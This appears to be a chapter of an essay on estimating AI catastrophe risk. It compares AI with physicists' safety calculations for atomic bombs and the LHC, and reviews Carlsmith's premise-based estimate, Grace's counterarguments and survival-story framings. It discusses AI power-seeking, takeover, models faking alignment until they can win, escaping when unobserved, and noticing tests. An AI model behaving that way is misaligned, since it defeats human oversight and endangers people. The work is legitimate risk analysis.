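Yudkowsky and Soares claim that there is no simple, predictable relationship between what developers train for and what an AI ends up wanting. Their claim should lose support if researchers could examine new models and repeatedly predict what they would do in situations very unlike their training, even as the models became more capable. Failed predictions would support the claim, but they wouldn't show that the unpredicted goals were deadly.

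S.K.'s version suggests a more direct test. If AIs behave well only because they can't win, they should behave worse when they believe they can. Researchers could lead a capable model to think it had a safe opportunity to escape or seize power, and see whether it tried. Repeated refusals should count against the theory. But as S.K. says, today's best models can probably tell when someone is testing them, so a defender could explain any refusal by saying the model saw through the trick. That may sometimes be true, but unless researchers can independently check what the model believed, a defender who says it every time makes the theory impossible to test, as Mechanize's writers complained.

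### Two other ways to use a scenario

Nielsen uses a scenario to find out where people disagree, and says it isn't intended to convince anyone. It begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to design and help release a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Nielsen then raises objections and improves the scenario in reply. One objection is that companies will train their AIs to refuse. He answers that armies and some open-source groups won't want such limits, and that one group of researchers needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Another is that such a virus may be impossible. He answers that scientists once accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse. A third is that nobody wants the world to end, and he answers with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made sarin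 gas and tried to start the apocalypse. He thinks the best objection is that police, controls on laboratory equipment and defensive AI will stop the attack. He agrees that they will in the short term, but doubts that they will keep working if AI advances faster than institutions can adapt. The scenario doesn't depend on an AI having a bad goal, so someone who rejects every premise of the argument about paperclip-making AI can still take it seriously.

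There is a practical limit to how far a scenario like this can be improved, because one that left a virus expert with no objections would be close to a set of instructions. Nielsen describes how the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that one way of making a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After his remarks appeared in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs. So a writer may have a good reason to leave out a dangerous step, but readers can't tell whether the writer knows the step, and they shouldn't count its absence as evidence.

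AI 2027, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is meant as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten praises it as a boring story. An AI gradually becomes misaligned during its company's internal tests, the company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand over control of the economy bit by bit because it makes economic sense. The scenario dates its claims, and its authors have graded them against events. Nobody can grade the Sable story this way, because it leaves the timing open. But AI 2027's earliest claims are mostly about how fast AI improves, and getting those right does little to show that an AI will pretend to be aligned until it can win. A missed date wouldn't refute the ending either, since the same takeover could happen five years later.

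## Two physics disasters judged by calculation alone

Physicists have assessed the risk of two disasters that nobody could safely test, much as engineers judge a bridge by testing its steel on smaller loads: a nuclear explosion that sets fire to the atmosphere, and a particle collider that makes a black hole which swallows the Earth. Both times they decided it was safe to go ahead, and neither disaster happened. That doesn't show that they reasoned well, because a reckless decision can also turn out well, so their reasoning has to be judged by the calculations themselves.

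### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, some physicists planning the first atomic bomb met at the University of California, Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Fusion releases energy, and air is mostly nitrogen, so the burning air might heat the air next to it until that fused too, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe, who would lead the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot air loses energy. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's account, in which Oppenheimer also asked about the hydrogen in the oceans. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men concluded that they needed more experiments. But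 when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a classified report the following year. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces heat, so they compared those two rates for a patch of air at each temperature.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. They share it with nearby nuclei, which keeps the air hot enough for more fusion. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot patch.

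Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the energy lost by the energy produced and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. They had no measured fusion rate, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch, as if the electric repulsion between them didn't exist.

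Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1. According to the abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" at any temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the lowest safety factor, about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV (roughly 116 billion degrees).

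The factor of 1.6 means that air at that temperature would burn if real energy production were more than 60% higher than the calculated figure. The conclusion was protected against such an error in two separate ways, because the three physicists had tried to overestimate production and because no bomb comes close to that temperature. Wiescher and Langanke say that explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei move too slowly to overcome their repulsion very often.

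The fusion rate was the weakest part of the calculation, and the report called for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data was wanted. The physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's team had assumed. A laboratory could safely measure the number the answer depended on, without anyone trying to ignite the atmosphere.

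The public heard much less about this. Before the underwater tests of 1946, their commander, Admiral William Blandy, promised that the bomb would not turn the sea into gas and drop every ship to the bottom, and that it would "not destroy gravity". Wiescher says Blandy was right, because hydrogen and oxygen nuclei react extremely rarely and release little energy. Anyone who wanted to check Blandy's claim could read Bethe's article from that March on whether air or water could explode. But the report with the safety factor is dated August, after the tests, and it stayed secret until 1979.

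### The reaction that the designers left out

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller missed a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission didn't affect their conclusion, but a similar one eight years later was much more serious.

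In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the relevant physics but had left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Lithium-7 supplied most of the energy.

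The designers' prediction was too low by a factor of between two and four. An error of that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair to Teller's team, because the Bravo designers were giving their best estimate, whereas his team deliberately overestimated the reaction rate. But overestimating the rate of one reaction gives no protection against another that nobody thought to include. The Bravo designers were also experts in a hard science who knew the stakes were high, so expertise and fear of the consequences are not enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

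### Old stars as a substitute experiment

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together at enormous energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes. Ordinary gravity is far too weak for that, but some theories add extra dimensions of space, in which gravity becomes much stronger at tiny distances. Even then, physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) worked out what would happen if Hawking were wrong and the black holes never evaporated.

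An obvious answer is that the Earth has survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some of these collisions are equivalent to more than 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV), compared with 14 TeV at the LHC.

This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so anything they create carries the ray's momentum and keeps moving at close to the speed of light. At the LHC, two beams meet head-on, and some of what they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The difference in speed wouldn't matter for an electrically charged black hole, because the Earth or the Sun would stop even a fast one. But a fast uncharged black hole would pass straight through both, so the Earth's survival doesn't show what a slow one would do.

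Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for something dense enough to stop an uncharged black hole. White dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, have about as much mass as the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. Neutron stars are denser still. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, so if stable black holes could destroy a planet, the ones produced by cosmic rays should have been destroying white dwarfs. Yet astronomers see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

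To turn this into a proper bound, Giddings and Mangano asked how far from the black hole the unusually strong gravity would reach before the ordinary law took over. A longer reach lets a black hole pull in more matter and grow faster. If the reach is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs, so the survival of those stars shows that no such black holes exist. Every possible reach falls within at least one of these ranges, and those between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall within both.

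To be pessimistic in both cases, they also had to assume the fastest possible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the stars. If they had assumed fast growth for both, the stars would have seemed easier to destroy than they really are, and their survival would have seemed more reassuring than it should.

A natural experiment covers only the conditions that occur in nature, so physicists have to repeat the check for more powerful machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does this for a proposed 100 TeV collider, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars.

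Such evidence is easy to misread, as an older safety argument shows. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. Physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence that high-energy collisions are harmless. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to discuss the matter would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. The white dwarfs largely avoid the problem, because a black hole could destroy a distant star without harming anyone here, and astronomers could notice that old white dwarfs were missing.

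### When the argument itself may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano did give a figure in a talk, less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody would worry about a risk that small if they could be sure of the number, but Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated probability is the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument is unsound is called model error.

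Their formula takes both possibilities into account. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The total risk is the chance that the argument is sound multiplied by the risk in that case, plus the chance that it is flawed multiplied by the risk in that case.

Suppose a safety report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in ten thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the report's figure. For a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, the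 world's population when Ord and colleagues did their calculation, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 650.

Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw. Refining the report until its calculated risk was 10⁻⁴⁰ would still leave the total at about one in ten million. Asking someone else to look for mistakes could reduce it much more.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may be more careful, but a long argument has more places to go wrong. One safety paper for the New York collider took around 30 steps to show that the machine was very unlikely to produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more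 of the same. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, whereas the paper put the risk of disaster at less than two in a billion per year.

The total risk depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is much harder to estimate. The table holds the calculated risk fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

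| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Compared with the calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 2 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | about the same |

Ord and colleagues thought that few people would claim to know this number for the LHC, and that it would be too bold to put it below 0.15% without a real argument. This seems too pessimistic about black holes. A mistake in a proof of safety only takes us back to what we would have believed without the proof. If Giddings and Mangano had made an error about white dwarfs, disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, a failure of Hawking's prediction, and some way for the black holes to lose their charge without evaporating. Those are good reasons for a low number, though nobody can say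 exactly how low.

A second argument also helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster when both are flawed is one in ten thousand, model error adds only one in ten billion, which is less than the calculated risk. Giddings and Mangano's case has something like this structure. The claim that black holes evaporate comes from quantum theory, while the claim about white dwarfs relies mainly on the ages of stars, so a mistake in one needn't affect the other.

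Some critics said this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. With the collider, physicists could describe how a disaster might happen. The answer is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what is plausible, and that judgement can't come from the formula.

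### What the physicists had

In both cases, physicists began with equations that had passed many tests. They knew how electrons lose energy and how gravity pulls in matter, but were unsure of particular numbers or of what happens in extreme conditions. AI researchers have no equations that predict which goals a system will acquire from its training, or how it will act on them once it is powerful.

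The physicists also had a quantity they could bound. If air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out, whatever else is true about the bomb. If a black hole needs longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow, the other details of its growth hardly matter. People can measure how well an AI system does on a test, but nobody has found a quantity that, below some limit, guarantees the system won't seize power.

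The collider physicists could also look at places where the dangerous event would already have happened if it were possible. When a cosmic ray strikes a white dwarf, the collision is the same kind as the one in the machine. The usual comparisons for AI, such as human evolution or a chess engine, are looser. Natural selection, for example, is a different process from training a neural network. Astronomers also don't know of any planets whose inhabitants built a superintelligence, so we can't check how many survived.

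Neither people who expect AI to cause disaster nor people who expect it to be safe can offer a calculation like Teller's. In 2008, someone worried about the LHC could read a detailed argument that it was harmless and try to find the mistake, but nobody has written an equivalent argument that superintelligence would be harmless.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the lack of objective probabilities separates AI risk from ordinary risk management only in degree. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had no large statistical trials to cite either. People often have to decide using rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore AI risk until somebody calculates it. But the *Challenger* engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, so their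 judgement had a firmer basis than most arguments about superintelligence.

Allowing for model error raises a tiny risk estimate and lowers a very high one, because almost any other number would be less extreme. Suppose an engineer calculates a 99% chance that a dam will burst this year, but there is a 20% chance that her argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of a burst if it is. The overall chance of a burst is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. The same correction applies to estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, whether they are close to zero or close to certainty.

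Five weeks after Castle Bravo exceeded its predicted yield, another laboratory's hydrogen bomb fell short of its own prediction. The laboratory tested the bomb at Bikini on 7 April 1954, expecting the equivalent of about a million tons of TNT. The yield was 110,000 tons, because neutrons from the bomb's first stage had heated the second stage too early.

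## An argument in six premises, with a probability for each

One way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to break the argument for it into separate claims and estimate how likely each one is. These estimates rely on judgment, because nobody can calculate the chance from well-tested equations the way physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method for the claim that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

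Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also have a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaZero doesn't qualify because its model covers only the board.

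Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities together.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
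| Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce a revision that large. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the overall probability to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%.

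Carlsmith's premise about difficulty is that it will be much easier to build a system that looks fine in some situations than one that behaves well in every situation it meets. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a system that researchers trained to collect apples in a virtual world while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept picking them up in places without monsters. Anyone who had watched it only among monsters would have thought it was working perfectly.

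Carlsmith's argument doesn't need a machine that maximises anything, a sudden leap in ability, or a single AI without rivals. He deliberately put less weight on these features than many earlier writers had, so objections to them don't refute his argument.

### Disagreeing with one premise

A critic can dispute one premise of this argument without having to find fault with a story. Neil deGrasse Tyson, who said he would shoot the paperclip machine, was in effect denying that power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control. Yann LeCun, who saw no reason why engineers would leave out the brakes, was denying that safe systems are much harder to build. If LeCun gave that premise 10% and accepted Carlsmith's other numbers, his total would be 1.3%.

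Giving each premise a probability also makes it easier to see where two people disagree. Nate Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and thought the risk was far higher. He used three premises, giving 85% to APS systems becoming possible by 2070, 95% to their being difficult to make safe, and 95% to catastrophe if people deploy unsafe ones, for a total of about 77%. If Carlsmith had replaced only his own 65% for the first premise with Soares's 85%, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 6.7%. So most of their disagreement is about what happens after people can build such systems, and little of it is about how soon that will be.

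In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to review his report and give their own probabilities for its premises.

### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

Soares worried that the number of premises had itself lowered Carlsmith's answer. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

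One surprising result doesn't show that 2% was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the method can go wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is much stronger than he looks and has a 95% chance of surviving each stage. Otherwise, his chance at each stage is 45%. Before the race starts, his chance of surviving any particular stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but his actual chance of surviving all six stages is 0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or about 8%.

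The forecaster's answer is five times too low because he ignored what surviving the earlier stages would show about the candidate. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth is about 86%. The forecaster should have estimated Trump's chance of winning the last stage given that he had already won the other five, but in 2015 it was hard to take seriously the possibility that he would get that far.

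Yudkowsky sees two other causes. People don't like to give any step a probability as high as 98%, so each extra step greatly lowers the overall probability. They also forget that an event can happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is meant to avoid the forecaster's mistake. But it is hard to fully imagine the world those premises describe. To judge whether humanity would lose power permanently, he has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power. People in that world have evidently failed to control their AI systems, which makes further failure more likely. But the damage would also have frightened them, and they might shut the dangerous systems down. Taking the earlier premises seriously could therefore move his 40% in either direction.

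Carlsmith added an appendix that checks his estimate by asking the question again with fewer steps. His figures imply that if APS systems become possible by 2070, the chance that they cause a catastrophe is 5.1 / 65, or about 8%. He can also estimate that chance directly. If he gets 20%, the total rises from 5.1% to 13%, and he has to change either the direct estimate or one of the numbers in the table.

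In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith made the opposite point, that assigning one probability to a whole claim can hide how many steps it requires. "AI will take over" sounds like one event, and someone who gives it 50% may not have noticed that people must first build such systems, then deploy unsafe ones, and then fail to recover. Both mistakes are real, so it is better to make the estimate both ways than to trust whichever way gives the number one already believed.

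Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, objected in the comments on the draft report that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed to him far too confident. His objection makes Carlsmith's estimate look less cautious, because that confidence needs reasons too. It doesn't show that 5% is wrong, since people are rightly more than 95% confident about many things.

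### Premises made of vague words

Some forecasters have a different worry about long arguments, which makes them distrust high estimates. Each step uses concepts such as "power", "goal" and "strategic awareness", and a concept may fit the world well enough at one step but not at the next. The premises can then all sound true without leading to the conclusion. Müller and Cannon said this happens when "intelligence" changes meaning.

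"Seeking power" can describe very different behaviours. An AI agent that quietly reserves extra computing time to finish its work is seeking power in some sense, and developers may well find this behaviour hard to remove. An agent that wants to control governments is seeking power in a far more extreme sense. Someone could accept the premise about difficulty because she is thinking of the first agent, then accept the premise about damage because she is thinking of the second.

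Carlsmith tries to prevent shifts in meaning between premises with definitions such as the trillion-dollar threshold, but he admits that many of his concepts are imprecise and warns readers that they may mislead. If the meaning has a 10% chance of shifting at each of the five links between premises, the chance that it stays the same throughout is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Someone who had estimated 80% would then get only 47% from the argument, and would need a separate reason to expect a catastrophe if the argument fails.

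As with other kinds of model error, the effect on a low estimate is less clear, because there may be future dangers that nobody has described in these terms. Vague concepts are therefore a strong objection to near certainty, but they don't show that the risk is low.

### Asking how humanity survives

Carlsmith has to defend all six of his claims, since refuting any one of them defeats his argument. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, shifts the burden of proof to the critics. It starts with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these is false, and the paper asks them to explain how that premise fails. It calls such an explanation a survival story and discusses four.

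In one story, the science is too hard and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI. They doubt this, given the talent and money going into AI. They add that disaster may not require superintelligence, because millions of AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but they are asking about the next few thousand years.

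Alternatively, humanity could ban the research. Every country would have to agree and keep to the ban, although each could gain by breaking it. A third possibility is that AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that lead it to leave us alone. Two reasons to doubt this are that AIs and humans would compete for resources, and that AIs would have a reason to resist people who plan to control them.

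Or people might catch and disable every AI that aims to destroy them. Every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over a long time. If the chance of a fatal failure were only 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply their chances of failure. Each figure below is the chance that a story fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

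| | Science is too hard | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Someone hopeful about AI's goals | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this number to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three (34% versus 99.99%). They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower figure requires high confidence in particular stories. Someone who gives the first two stories an 80% chance between them must give the other two at least 75% to keep the total risk under 5%.

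Their stories also imply different actions, which sometimes conflict. They imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the device and kills everyone. If a ban is humanity's best hope, preventing a smaller accident could do harm. They don't conclude that people should allow such accidents, since an accident does damage of its own and may not lead to a ban. But someone who believes in oversight would want to build the device as soon as possible, while someone who believes in a ban would at least have to consider whether to build it.

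The reversal is useful because it presses sceptics to say what they expect to happen instead. A person who says only that the takeover stories are silly has not said whether he expects AI to stop improving, governments to ban it, or engineers to make it safe. When he does, he may find his own story as speculative as the ones he rejected. For example, the confident reply that "we'll just switch it off" is a prediction about every powerful AI system that anyone will ever build.

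But Cappelen and colleagues, like Carlsmith, calculate the probability of disaster by multiplying the probabilities of several failures, so adding steps lowers their total too. If the moderate optimist thinks of a fifth survival story and gives it a 50% chance, her risk falls to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues mention several candidates, such as hostile AIs that hold each other in check, but count these as special cases of the original four, though someone else could reasonably list them separately.

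Pushing the total the other way requires describing survival as the outcome that needs many steps, as Soares proposed. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask whether humanity reaches a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether it avoids one. Suppose reaching that state requires developers to solve the technical problem, every company to use the solution, and governments to stop anyone who won't. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all three happen 51% of the time, which leaves a 49% chance of never reaching safety.

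The same person can sound relaxed or terrified depending on which of these framings she uses, but the resulting estimates can't all reflect what she believes. If she gets a 5% chance of disaster from one and 49% from another, she should find out why. She may have counted the same doubt twice, or she may be treating every year without a permanent solution as a disaster, when humanity could also get by without one.

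Neither side automatically has the burden of proof. A court puts it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. That rule guides what the court does under uncertainty and doesn't change the probability that the defendant is guilty.

### Looking for the gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace looks for gaps in the argument. Her outline starts with the assumption that superhuman AI will be goal-directed, followed by the claims that its goals will probably be disastrous and that it will be able to take control. For each gap she finds, Grace sketches what the world might look like if that gap matters, so sceptics also have scenarios that people can compare with events.

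One gap concerns how close an AI's values have to be to ours. The usual argument is that we can't get them exactly right, and that even a small error would lead to a future we would consider worthless. Grace agrees that the values won't be exactly right, but points out that human values cover a range. Two thoughtful people may disagree however long they reflect, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how she reflected. Letting an AI with values in this range decide the future wouldn't obviously be worse for you than letting some other human decide it.

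Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one part can ruin the rest. If an AI knew everything about what people enjoy except that they get bored, it might give them the same perfect moment for ever. Grace compares this omission to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory may do that, but AI systems that learn from photographs produce faces with noses. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory could easily forget boredom, while a system that learned them from many examples probably wouldn't. In her sketch of a world where she is right, superintelligent AIs have slightly inaccurate copies of human goals, and people can't tell from an AI's intentions whether they belong to an AI or a person.

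Grace acknowledges the most serious problem, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its makers want. Its real values could then be almost anything, however good its behaviour looked. The face comparison is also weak because a nearly right picture is good enough, but a powerful system pursuing nearly right values would look for the actions that score highest by those values. Some of these may score highly only because of the error, which is Russell's point about unmeasured variables. Grace's reply is therefore strong against the idea that any error is fatal, but weaker against the worry that optimisation will find the errors and make them larger.

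Another gap concerns whether taking over the world would be worth the trouble. Grace uses her own wish for some good romance as an example. Ruling the universe might help her a little, but taking it over would require so much effort and so many resources that it is a ridiculous plan for almost any human goal. An AI would probably find takeover easier than she would, but the argument works only if it is so much easier that takeover becomes the best plan available. In her sketch, AIs try to increase Amazon's market share within roughly legal limits. Killing everyone is never the best way for them to sell more, though people do buy an incredible amount from Amazon and sometimes wonder if it is too much.

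Whether Grace is right depends on how much of its goal the AI can achieve without a takeover. Suppose a sales system can achieve 90% of its goal by working normally. A takeover would achieve 100% if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the system should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. Suppose another system's goal is to get as much of something as possible, and controlling the world would get it a thousand times more. Even a 0.2% chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. The objection is therefore strong for goals that an AI can mostly satisfy in ordinary ways, at least until it becomes almost certain to win, but much weaker for goals like the paperclip maximiser's.

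Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match what people in general want, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, but most people regard them as a source of manageable problems. A defender can answer that corporations consist of human beings, who can refuse orders and who die if everyone dies. This is a good answer, but Grace's point is that the argument has to include it, because otherwise the argument also implies that corporations should have destroyed us.

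In one of her 2022 sketches, Grace imagined a world in which people mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies have since put a great deal of effort into agents that pursue tasks for hours, which weakens her objection that AI may not be goal-directed. This has little bearing on her other objections, because such an agent may still not seek to rule the world. Grace concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could find disaster overwhelmingly likely.

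### Starting at 50% or at 1%

Two people can read Carlsmith and Grace with equal care and still disagree widely, because they started with very different views. Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel on a forum for effective altruists, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He suggests that it may be reasonable for someone who first hears of such a risk to give it roughly a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If researchers then come to understand the risk much better, they will usually worry less. Climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, whereas people who study misaligned AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Even if the real danger from misaligned AI is small, it is hard to see how they could become confident of that.

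AI's high ranking among existential risks may therefore reflect our ignorance more than the danger AI poses. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. A woman who finds a lump may correctly expect the biopsy to show it is harmless. Until she has the result, she is right to worry more about the lump than about an ache her doctor has already explained. Similarly, someone can expect that understanding AI better would probably reassure him, and still make AI his priority because he doesn't understand it well.

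When the evidence is weak, people's conclusions depend heavily on their starting probabilities. Suppose two people agree that a new finding is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The one who started at 50% should move to 67%, and the one who started at 1% should move to 2%. Both have reasoned correctly, but one now thinks a catastrophe is probable and the other still thinks it very unlikely.

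Worried people sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone. Garfinkel thinks people who ask this are starting from a high probability and assuming that we need evidence to bring it down. He starts from a low one and wants arguments that would bring it up. He also says it is unclear how anyone should choose a starting point here, or even quite what one is, so he isn't surprised that estimates vary so much. Bales and colleagues also find little agreement on how likely catastrophe is, and advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that it is plausible.

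The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, and fear that they make guesses look like measurements. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, which leaves only personal judgement. Forecasters can demonstrate good judgement on questions that resolve often, like elections, but nobody has such a track record for human extinction.

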